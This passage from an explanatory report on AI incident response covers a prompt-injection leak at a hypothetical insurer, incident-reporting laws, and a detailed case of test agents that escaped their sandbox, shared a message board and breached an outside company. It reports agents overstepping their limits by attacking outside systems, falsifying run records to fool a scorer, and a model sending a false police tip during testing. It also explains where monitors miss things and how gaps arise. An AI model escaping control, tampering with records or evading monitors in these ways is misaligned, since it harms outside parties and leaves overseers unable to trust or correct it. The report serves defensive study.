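At 15:00, analysts searching 30 days of logs find the first session in which a policyholder's upload contained similar hidden text. The evidence is now "seen in use". Severity stays at 2, but the insurer now faces an attacker as well as a weakness, so responders stop the automatic deletion of logs and preserve the records of the accounts involved.

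The search ends at 17:30, having found 40 matching sessions besides the researcher's own. In three of them the assistant sent data outside the company, so severity rises to 1. One of the three is the session behind the alert that the analyst had closed 11 days before. Two of the sessions sent a single record each and the third sent a broker's list of 61 clients, exposing 63 people in total.

Three successes in 40 is 7.5%, close to the 6% in the test, which suggests the isolated copy behaves much like the live system. If 20 of the 40 had succeeded, the attackers would probably have had a better method than the one the team tested.

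The search has probably missed some sessions. When the analysts run it over the records of the 200 test attempts, it finds 80% of them. If it does equally well on real attacks, the logs contain about 50, of which 10 are still unfound. With a 6% success rate, the chance that at least one of those 10 sent data out is

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%.

The upload feature has also been live for 75 days, so the insurer doesn't know how many people were affected in the first 45. The record should therefore give the number as "at least 63".

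Analysts may want an AI model to help them read the 40 sessions, but those sessions contain text written to take over an AI model. CoSAI recommends running such a model in an isolated environment. According to the National Law Review, the October practices recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from outside the family under investigation cross-check them. Models from different families are less likely to make the same mistake, though one planted text could still mislead them all.

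### When the legal clocks start

By 17:30 the insurer knows that personal data has reached an attacker, so its most urgent legal duty may come from data-protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company normally has 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal-data breach to notify the regulator. CoSAI notes that all 50 US states also have breach-notification laws, and that a company needs lawyers to work out which ones apply.

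Laws written specifically for AI incidents mostly apply to the developers of the most capable models.

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours |
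| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | For critical infrastructure: becoming aware of a serious disruption that the model caused or is reasonably suspected of causing | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The California text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts an event as a critical safety incident only if it involves death, bodily injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", or falls under the rule on deceptive models. A catastrophic risk is a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The leak of 63 policy records wouldn't qualify even if the insurer had trained the model itself. A break-in by a test agent that injured nobody probably wouldn't either, unless the model had also deceived its developer.

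New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's but kept a much shorter reporting deadline, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. The deadline can also start earlier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's deadline starts once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, whereas California's starts when the incident is discovered. A claim or a successful test will rarely be enough to start New York's deadline, because no harm has occurred, but the first sign that somebody has used the technique might be.

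The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers serious incidents with high-risk systems, and Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). The deadlines in the table come from summaries of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, also gives five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. BCLP attributes both deadlines to the Act, while ALLAI attributes the two-day deadline to the code. A developer that hasn't signed the code should check the Act before relying on either deadline.

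After the first report, signatories send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must also keep incident reports for at least five years, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

All these deadlines depend on what the company knew and when, so the intake record must show when each fact arrived. If the insurer were a frontier developer and the harm were serious enough, a New York regulator could argue that the closed alert had supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred 11 days earlier, and that the 72 hours would therefore have run out before the researcher wrote. For this reason, an engineer who merges records must never overwrite the earliest date.

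With a 72-hour limit, it would be safer to tell the legal team as soon as the evidence reaches "seen in use". In CoSAI's sample division of duties, an engineer declares the incident, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and the legal team is only informed of it.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents in California, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a similar channel in New York, so a regulator may hear about an incident before the developer reports it. Both states' forms cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, all of which a complete intake record already contains. California also lets a developer amend its report later, so the developer gains little by waiting for a full explanation before filing.

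Companies may still hesitate to report incidents because they fear admitting fault. The Commission considers a report not to be an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* leaves open whether that will hold in practice. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, and New York does the same, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The National Law Review advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct investigations so they can keep the analysis confidential in court. That could make it harder to follow the October practices, which recommend giving affected parties timelines and transcripts. The insurer could keep a factual timeline that it is willing to share and put legal analysis in a separate document.

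People and companies affected by an incident also have practical reasons to need quick notice. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm one from May. A victim that keeps logs for 30 days would already have lost its records from the time of the breach. The insurer should write to the 63 people that week and give the broker the dates and addresses involved.

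### Restarting and closing

Before it lifts the hold, the insurer has to show that the repair works. As with clean replays, showing that the success rate is below the 1% tolerance takes 299 attempts that all fail, or 473 if one succeeds, so running the same 200 attempts again isn't enough. The attempts should include wordings that the engineers who built the repair haven't seen.

The National Law Review lists further conditions that the October practices set for restarting agents. Operators should rebuild from verified copies of the model and software. They should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work, and check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Someone then documents the decision and the remaining risk. The insurer can test its new monitor rule by replaying the 40 sessions. The rule isn't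 ready if it misses any of them, and flagging all 40 is only a basic check because the team used those sessions to write it.

If developers correct a model during training only when a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to avoid the monitor. For incidents during training, the agencies call for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour behind the incident nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect.

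Microsoft recommends setting explicit criteria for ending the watch period after each stage. A number of observed attacks is a better criterion than a number of days. The insurer saw 40 attacks in 30 days, or about 19 in two weeks. If the repair did nothing and 6% of attacks still succeeded, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of two weeks without a leak. To be 95% sure that the repair had made a difference, the insurer would need to see 49 attacks that all fail, which would take about 37 days at that rate. The rate may not last, because the forum post could attract more attackers and a working repair could deter them.

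The owner can close the incident once the watch period is over, the record includes a cause and how certain it is, the insurer has contacted affected people, and the legal reports have been submitted. CoSAI recommends a review within one to two weeks of resolution. The record must also link to three pieces of new work before the owner can close the incident.

### What each incident adds to the four sources

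Every confirmed incident should produce an evaluation case, a monitor rule and a red-team exercise.

The insurer's evaluation case is a set of 300 documents with hidden instructions in varied wordings, which the team runs before each release and every week on the live system. The monitor rule raises an alert when the assistant reads an upload and then sends a policy record to an address that isn't on the policy. In the red-team exercise, testers try to get the same result by another route, such as a calendar invitation. They also check whether an alert reaches a responder in time, because the monitor raised an alert 11 days before the report and the failure was in triage. The testers shouldn't know how the rule works, or they may test only the cases it covers.

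CoSAI suggests using material from incidents in later training, so that the model learns to resist the attack. A company that does this should keep some of the 300 documents out of the training data, because a model trained on all of them may get a perfect score only because it has memorized them.

This extra work accumulates. The insurer handles 100,000 sessions a day, so if each new rule flags one harmless session in 10,000, it adds ten false alerts a day. After 50 incidents, the rules produce 500 a day, which take 125 hours to read at 15 minutes each. The team therefore has to combine overlapping rules and retire old ones on their review dates. Evaluation cases take less effort to keep, because a computer can run them overnight and nobody reads the passing results.

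### How the published designs compare

None of the four main published designs covers this whole process in detail, and none comes with measured results.

| Design | Most useful for | Main gap | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI, framework 1.0 | Log fields, roles, containment for each type of system | Agents that misbehave without an attacker | Existing security standards and five case studies |
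| Microsoft's three stages | Speed of containment, watch periods | Time lost before anyone declares an incident | No incident data or tests |
| Japan AI Safety Institute's two measures | Checking beforehand what operators can see and stop | Detailed steps for responders | Three imagined scenarios |
| US practices of October 2026 | Agents in training and testing: evidence, shutdown, restart | Outsiders whom an agent harms | SP 800-61r3, government tests of models, industry feedback |

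CoSAI covers misbehaving agents in one entry in a list of incident types, using the example of an agent that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". The US practices concentrate instead on agents that nobody attacked. They recommend placing "canaries" (here, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its limits) and treating a monitored model's output as a possible attack on the monitor.

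ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the US practices draw on the government's experience running secure tests of frontier models and on feedback from an industry task group. This gives them better support than the other designs have, though the agencies' experience is with testing rather than customer services like the insurer's. Several of the practices also match the failures behind the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July.

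The Japan AI Safety Institute describes three invented cases, each before and after a company adopts its approach. In one, hidden text in an FAQ makes a call-centre assistant tell customers that all returns are free. Before the approach is adopted, none of the three companies in the supply chain can find the cause, and management moves the project back to a trial. After it is adopted, the system spots the edited text at once and switches to a safe copy. Because the case is invented, this success isn't evidence that the approach works.

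CoSAI's framework also contains machine-readable playbooks based on CACAO 2.0, a standard for writing a response as a series of structured steps for programs or people to carry out. Companies can exchange these playbooks, and a digital signature shows whether anyone has altered one. Someone who could edit a playbook might switch off the response or use it to shut down the service.

The sample playbooks need work before a company can use them. The one for prompt injection scans inputs, isolates the session or disables the agent, alerts the security team, and then logs the incident. Its type is given as "incident-response" and it uses "decision" steps, but the framework's own lists of CACAO types include neither, so software that enforces the standard would probably reject it. It also lacks an owner, a time limit and a step for saving evidence before containment.

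A more serious problem is that the sample acts on every detection. If the monitor's precision were 7.4%, as in the example of 10,010 sessions, the sample would isolate more than 12 harmless sessions for each real attack. Isolating a session may cause little enough disruption to justify that, but disabling an agent that thousands of customers use probably doesn't. Before a company lets software act alone, it should add the monitor's measured precision and the disruption caused by the pause to the playbook's conditions.

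Until somebody publishes results, a company can measure its own process. CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, along with hands-on drills that measure response times. Microsoft recommends at least one exercise a year on an AI-specific scenario. The insurer could slip ten realistic test signals into the intake queue over three months, some from each source, and record how long it takes for each to reach an owner and for a containment action to be in place. It should keep a private list of these tests, as it would for a red team, so that nobody reports an invented breach to a regulator.

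## Why did early warnings not prevent the Hugging Face breach of July 2026?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents overstepping in its research environment three times in the previous seven weeks. The first two times, the activity continued. The third time, OpenAI repaired the route the agents had used and restarted the tests.

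Most of what outsiders know about these warnings comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must build a working attack on a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store. They found ways to use it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage.

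The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (programs that process uploaded datasets) and copied four private code repositories. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with such tests.

A warning can fail in four ways. Detection fails when nothing raises a signal. Interpretation fails when somebody sees the signal but misjudges it. Escalation fails when the signal doesn't reach someone who can act on it in time. Ownership fails when nobody is clearly responsible for the decision. The last column of the table is an inference from the published accounts, not a finding by either company.

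| Date | Signal | Who saw it | Decision | What they lacked | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent uses a message board and reaches the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team | Not published | Not published | Escalation, perhaps ownership |
| 27 June | Alert for a network scan | OpenAI's on-call responders | Let the test continue | Apparently, that agents had administrator rights | Interpretation |
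| 5 July | Alert after an outage | OpenAI's incident responders | Rebuild Artifactory; resume tests on 7 July | Leaders didn't know about the message board | Escalation |
| 8–13 July | No alert in OpenAI's account | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as is known | None | Any view of the agents' reasoning | Detection |
| 11–13 July | Linked anomalies in security logs | Hugging Face | Cut off access on 13 July | Who was running the agents | Escalation, probably |
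| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI | Ask whether its own data was affected | Any suspicion of its own agents | Interpretation |
| 19 July | Alert for unusual use of credentials | OpenAI's responders | Stop the tests 5.5 hours later | Any link to Hugging Face | Slow containment |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files | Both companies | Contain, then disclose on 21 July | | |

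### Three warnings before the breach

In late May, agents in training runs got onto the internet through Artifactory for the first time. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. OpenAI doesn't name the team or report what it did next. The team may have thought the behaviour was harmless, or told somebody who did nothing. The leaders responsible for incident detection and response still didn't know about the board six weeks later.

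On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points to see which are open. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The detector worked and triage found the right cause, but the responders misjudged how much it mattered. ExploitGym is supposed to make agents hack, so a port sweep can look like a sign that the test is going well. The responders apparently didn't know that agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before. OpenAI describes finding the evidence only on 5 July, nine days after the agents gained those rights.

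A runbook for hacking tests should therefore have responders check where the activity happened. An agent is doing its task when it scans its assigned target, but not when it scans the company's research network. By that rule, the responders had already established enough on 27 June to stop the run.

The third warning began as a reliability problem when the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July. While restoring the service the next day, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer, JFrog. The rebuilt service was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July.

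This would have been a good response to a human break-in, where closing the way in and revoking the stolen credentials often keeps the intruder out. But these intruders were AI agents, and OpenAI started them again when it resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, an agent reached a public website by another route. That afternoon agents set up a new message board.

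The repair also left the agents' reason for misbehaving in place. ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of the 898. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. If OpenAI had removed the unsolved tasks before restarting, or at least watched those runs more closely, it would have dealt with most of the agents that had a reason to look for a way out.

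The accounts differ on what happened to the agents' messages during the July repair. Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, says OpenAI deleted them after the outage. The technical report says OpenAI preserved the old storage. Both can be true if OpenAI kept a copy and started the rebuilt service empty. Willison's version would mean that somebody handling the outage had seen the messages. The June responders certainly knew about the board, so the leaders' ignorance of it was a failure of escalation.

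### Six days without an alert

OpenAI's list of key events has no alert between 5 and 19 July. The company already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it used them mostly on internal coding work and had largely excluded research runs.

The agents left plenty of evidence to find. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages. Many agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and recognised that the attack was outside their task.

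Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, because they had already found a way to generate the test answers but expected the scorer to reject them. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both described the attack instead as an attempt to get the answers. A monitor that checked only for stolen answers would have missed much of the activity that led to the breach.

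The attack then shrank without anyone at OpenAI deciding to stop it. A large share of the agents' runs ended together around the start of 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access on 13 July.

### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face did detect the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security alerts to separate real signals from noise, and the combination of several signals revealed the compromise.

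The disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week", probably on Monday the 13th. But a Hugging Face worker had first exposed internal data at 04:38 UTC on Saturday. The agents were active inside for about 58 hours, from then until the last action Hugging Face recovered, at 14:14 on Monday. Saturday was the busiest day, with 7,677 of the 17,613 recovered actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

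Hugging Face couldn't have seen all of those actions as they happened, because it reconstructed them from logs on an outside service that the agents had used as a base. Its timeline starts on 9 July and OpenAI's account of the breach starts on 11 July because the agents spent the first two days preparing outside Hugging Face's systems. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's figure of "roughly two and a half days" inside its systems, which fits the later date.

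After the attack, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that some signals went unanswered over the weekend, which would be a failure of escalation. However, the disclosure doesn't give the time of the first signal, so nothing conclusive may have appeared before Monday. OpenAI's three alerts also came on weekends, one of them the US Independence Day weekend, although the company doesn't blame staffing.

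Some of the evidence was public. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a security firm, describes two public repositories on Hugging Face where the agents stored tools and stolen files. The uploads began at 17:01 UTC on Saturday and continued for more than eight hours. The firm's software found the repositories and copied 510 items during the incident, but somebody has to read automatically collected files before they can serve as a warning.

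Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the breach. It first gave the attack logs to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and analysed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. A runbook should name a model for this kind of work, and someone should test it on real attack logs before an incident.

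### How the two companies found the link

The disclosure of 16 July described a swarm of AI agents, apparently built on software for security research, and stated that the model behind them was unknown. OpenAI got in touch as a possible victim, to ask whether its own data was affected. Willison dates this contact to 16 July, but the technical report gives 17 July and is the better source because it is OpenAI's own and came later.

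In the previous three weeks, OpenAI had twice caught ExploitGym agents attacking its own network. Searching the test logs for contact with Hugging Face would have been a sensible precaution and would have revealed the breach at least two days earlier. The connection is much easier to see in hindsight, but laboratories that run hacking tests can now adopt a rule of searching their own test logs whenever another organisation reports an attack by unidentified AI agents.

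New activity in OpenAI's own systems, not the breach itself, triggered the alert that led to the discovery. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the identities that Artifactory used. Some of the activity came from a different unreleased model that had found signing keys left behind by the earlier attack. Without the alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what its agents had done.

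Responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents had read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had kept on an outside account. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, but OpenAI's report doesn't state when. If Hugging Face had both details by 17 July, the companies could have made the connection that day by comparing technical details.

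Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, so the two companies' accounts aren't fully independent. Their agreement on the sequence of events is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the reasoning monitor it now runs would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. The page would then have gone out by 04:38 on 10 July, five hours before an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials to the board, so a prompt shutdown could have prevented the breach.

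The claim is plausible, because the board had been busy since the evening of 8 July. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it ran the test, which version of the monitor it used or how many false alarms the same settings would produce.

The independent investigation can't settle the matter. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI models. OpenAI defined the period covered and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. Six closely matched questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Both sides also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation were. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication. Greenblatt (2026) summarised the joint report for Redwood a day later in *Brief independent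 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, so the two organisations' publications count as one source.

A test on a known incident is most informative when the monitor fails it. If the monitor had missed 1,200 agents openly discussing how to cheat, OpenAI would have known that it was useless for this purpose. A pass shows that the monitor reads the right records and that its threshold isn't too high for this case. But it gives very little information about recall, because one catch in one try is consistent with any recall from 5% up, at 95% confidence. To show a recall of at least 90% with the same confidence, the monitor would have to catch 29 out of 29 independent incidents. The 1,200 agents don't count as 1,200 independent incidents, because they were copying one another.

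Even that calculation assumes that nobody designed the monitor with the test case in mind. OpenAI acknowledges that it improved the recall of its retrospective reviews "with the benefit of hindsight", and the same knowledge probably shaped the live monitor. For a fairer test, OpenAI could freeze the monitor's settings and then run it on incidents that its designers haven't studied, such as those from other laboratories' tests. It should also run the monitor on several weeks of ordinary hacking tests and publish the number of false alarms. That number could be large, because even harmless runs are full of text about exploits and stolen credentials.

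OpenAI also says that, in preliminary experiments, running the models with the software and instructions from Codex, its coding tool, cut their tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original level in some cases. It says a separate model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each tested run. These results are encouraging for customers, but they help less with capability tests, which leave out these product safeguards on purpose. Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough here. If about seven agents had attacked instead of 700, one of them could still have found the way in and posted it for the others.

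The two reports also conflict on whether the records were reliable. Wijk and colleagues found 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified the record of what it ran. These were small trials meant to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report resolves this. The true number is probably above 96, because the investigators' AI classifier missed tampering by the agent that had founded the board.

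For now, a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning has an advantage over one that reads only recorded actions, because the agents described their tampering plainly in their reasoning and showed no sign of trying to alter the record of that reasoning. Network logs from outside the agent's environment remain a useful second check.

Better detection also wouldn't have changed the decision to let the run continue, because the people who made it had received the alert of 27 June and understood what the agents were doing.

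### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new rules address that decision and set two separate 30-minute limits. The first is a goal for the notification system to tell security and research staff after a monitor flags concerning activity. The second applies to the most severe alerts, which page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't show conclusively within that time that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

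In the slowest case, the pause comes an hour after the monitor first flags a concern. In the July attack, agents uploaded the file that exposed Hugging Face's internal data at 04:35 on 11 July, and live credentials were on the message board by 05:04. If a monitor had first flagged the upload, a pause at 05:35 would have been too late to stop that theft. But it could still have prevented most of the damage, because the agents didn't run their own commands on Hugging Face's systems until 16:07.

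Under the rule, a test now stops unless somebody can show that the alert is false, so it stops even when responders are unsure. In June, the test continued because the default was to keep going until somebody found a reason to stop. The new rule would have stopped it, because responders had confirmed that the alert was real. They can no longer keep a test running by deciding that real activity is tolerable.

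The published rule applies only to the monitors that read reasoning, but all three of OpenAI's alerts between June and July came from tools that watch infrastructure. OpenAI is also writing severity levels that cover security signals, and it should apply the same 30 minutes to them. On 19 July, that would have triggered a pause at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets, though it could have stopped them only if it covered the right runs.

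When agents share a message board, it is hard to stop all the right runs, because stopping only the one that raised the alert would leave hundreds of others working from the same notes. OpenAI is building tools to halt every run of a given test or type of agent at once. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page. Until that works, the rule depends on a person responding.

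The rule also doesn't establish who decides when the three teams disagree. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. For the 30-minute limit, the simplest arrangement is to let any one team order a pause and require all three to agree before the run resumes.

The cost of false pauses depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, which OpenAI hasn't published. Suppose a laboratory gets 20 severe alerts a week, nearly all of them false, and clears 90% within half an hour. It then pauses a test twice a week, or 104 times a year. If each pause costs $40,000 in idle machines and delayed work, the rule costs about $4.2 million a year. It pays for itself if it prevents one breach a year costing more than that, or one every five years costing more than $21 million. With ten times as many alerts, these thresholds are ten times higher. The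 laboratory can lower them by building tests that save their state, so that a paused run can resume where it stopped.

Pausing one evaluation on 27 June would also have been far less disruptive than what OpenAI eventually had to do, even if the alert had turned out to mean nothing. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. It also had to rebuild the compromised systems and remove Artifactory from the environment.

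The pressure on staff is harder to measure. If one person from each of three teams spends half an hour on each alert, twenty alerts a week take 30 hours of staff time, some of it at night. People who have seen a hundred false alarms will be tempted to declare the next alert false just before the half hour ends, to keep a run going. As with a failed evaluation, the person who clears a severe alert should therefore have to record the evidence, and somebody outside the project should check a sample of those decisions each month.

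## Where does detection coverage commonly fail, and how can the gaps be found?

A coverage gap is a harm that could happen without any of an organisation's sources sending a signal to a responder. OpenAI had such a gap before the Hugging Face breach because its reasoning monitors largely left out research runs.

Most gaps in detection coverage occur because nobody monitors the system, another party holds the evidence, the harm is spread too thinly to notice, or several detection sources share a weakness and fail together.

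| Cause | Where it arises | Documented case | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody watches | Training and test environments | False tip to Philadelphia police, 2026 | Statements by the developer and the police |
| Nobody watches | Internal tools | Anthropic's contractor setting that turned off filters and logging | Press report |
| Nobody watches | Openly released models that others run | – | Reasoning from how such models work |
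| Somebody else holds the evidence | Evaluation partners | Gemini's breaches of three companies, 2026 | Statements to the press |
| Somebody else holds the evidence | Cloud providers and deployers | ShadowLeak, a flaw reported in 2025 | One research paper; otherwise expert opinion |
| Somebody else holds the evidence | Affected outsiders | Breach of an Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | Government documents |
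| Thinly spread harm | Many users or sessions | Claude's misrouted requests, 2025 | The developer's postmortem |
| Shared weakness | Sources with a common tool, supplier or assumption | Breaches in tests that involved the same outside firm | Press reports and developers' accounts |

### Systems that nobody watches

Companies tend to put their best monitors on the products that customers use. Agents in training or testing often run with fewer safeguards, and some can also access the internet.

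The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a run of this kind. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, it filled in a form on a police site about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description in the area. Anthropic's instructions prohibited five actions: buying anything, opening an account, logging in to one, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions. They did not rule out sending forms.

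A filter treated the false homicide tip as spam, so it misled no detective. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, ended the automated process and added a validation step for future tests, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Anthropic had not found the tip when it searched its transcripts in August, perhaps because it was looking for break-ins or didn't include these runs.

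A monitor that checked for the five forbidden actions might have missed the tip too. For agents on the open internet, it is safer to flag every message to an outside party unless someone approved the destination in advance.

Staff can also use AI services that the security team doesn't know about and so doesn't monitor. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call this "shadow AI" and worry about operators of power grids or water systems who use public chatbots for troubleshooting. Their evidence is a structured literature review and an imagined power-grid scenario, so it shows how such use could go wrong but not how often it does. A company can look for shadow AI by checking its network logs for connections to AI services and its expense claims for AI subscriptions.

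The developer of an openly released model can't see what people do with their copies. When Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse its attack logs, the model's developer received no prompts or outputs. It would have received none from an attacker running a copy either, and it couldn't have stopped the attacker by closing an account or withdrawing the copy. Evaluations and red-teaming before release matter more for such models because the developer afterwards depends on threat intelligence and reports from outsiders.

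### Evidence that somebody else holds

When developers hire a firm to run hacking tests, the firm may see what happened long before they do. In May 2026, the testing firm Irregular ran an exercise in which Google's Gemini had to retrieve data from a fictional company. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that the target shared its name with a real business and that somebody had left the internet connection open by mistake. In one run, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected network. In two others, it searched the web for the target's name, found credentials in public code repositories and used them to enter two more companies' systems.

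Irregular told Google in late July, after the news about Hugging Face. If Google had received every transcript on the day of the run, it could have checked them with its own monitors in May.

Google said that the model stopped each time it recognised a real system, and a Google vice president said it had "acted appropriately". Three stops in three runs are weak evidence that the model stops reliably, because at 95% confidence its true stopping rate could be as low as 37%. One of Anthropic's models also stopped in its original run but kept attacking in most of its restarts.

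Google disclosed the breaches only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. It considered disclosure unnecessary because the model had done no damage, and it compared the episode to a bug bounty. But companies with bounty programmes invite researchers to attack them under published rules, whereas Gemini reached these companies by accident.

The Medicare case shows how much depends on the affected party. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that an Australian minister released on 23 November 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It got the server to carry out its instructions, read parts of the program files and settings,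 and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI had a record of the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, at 2:42 a.m. The email went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first read it 35 and a half hours later during a "daily sweep". Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that the mailbox attracts hoaxes.

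Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 p.m., 88 days after the agent used the flaw and at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded it. Another attacker could have used it at any point during that time.

The agency was still reviewing its logs on 18 September, 91 days after the breach. If it had kept them for only 90 days, which TechRadar describes as typical, it would already have lost the records from 19 June.

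The evidence on cloud providers and deployers is mostly expert opinion. Sidhu and colleagues argue that no single organisation can see all the signals of an incident, because some may lie with partner companies, cloud providers and application developers. ShadowLeak shows that this problem exists in at least one design, because customers might have had no record of the theft.

### Harms spread too thinly

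Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers and deployers may be unable to detect some diffuse harms, which leaves only reports from the people affected. Those reports may be just as scattered.

Suppose 50 insurers rent the same model to assess claims, and a fault makes it wrongly reject 2,000 claims in a month. If one claimant in 100 complains, there are 20 complaints, an average of 0.4 per insurer. If those complaints are spread at random, there is only about a one-in-three chance that at least one insurer gets three or more, so no insurer is likely to see a pattern. The supplier would see all 20 if its contracts required insurers to pass complaints on, sorted by subject.

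Anthropic's misrouted requests of August 2025 are a documented case, though one that was easier to detect because some users could tell that their answers had got worse. Someone whose insurance claim was wrongly rejected may have nothing to compare the decision with, so the insurer has to compare outcomes itself, for example by sending the model pairs of invented claims that differ only in the claimant's age or address.

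### Sources that fail together

Suppose each of a company's four sources notices half of all incidents. If they miss different incidents at random, all four miss

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%.

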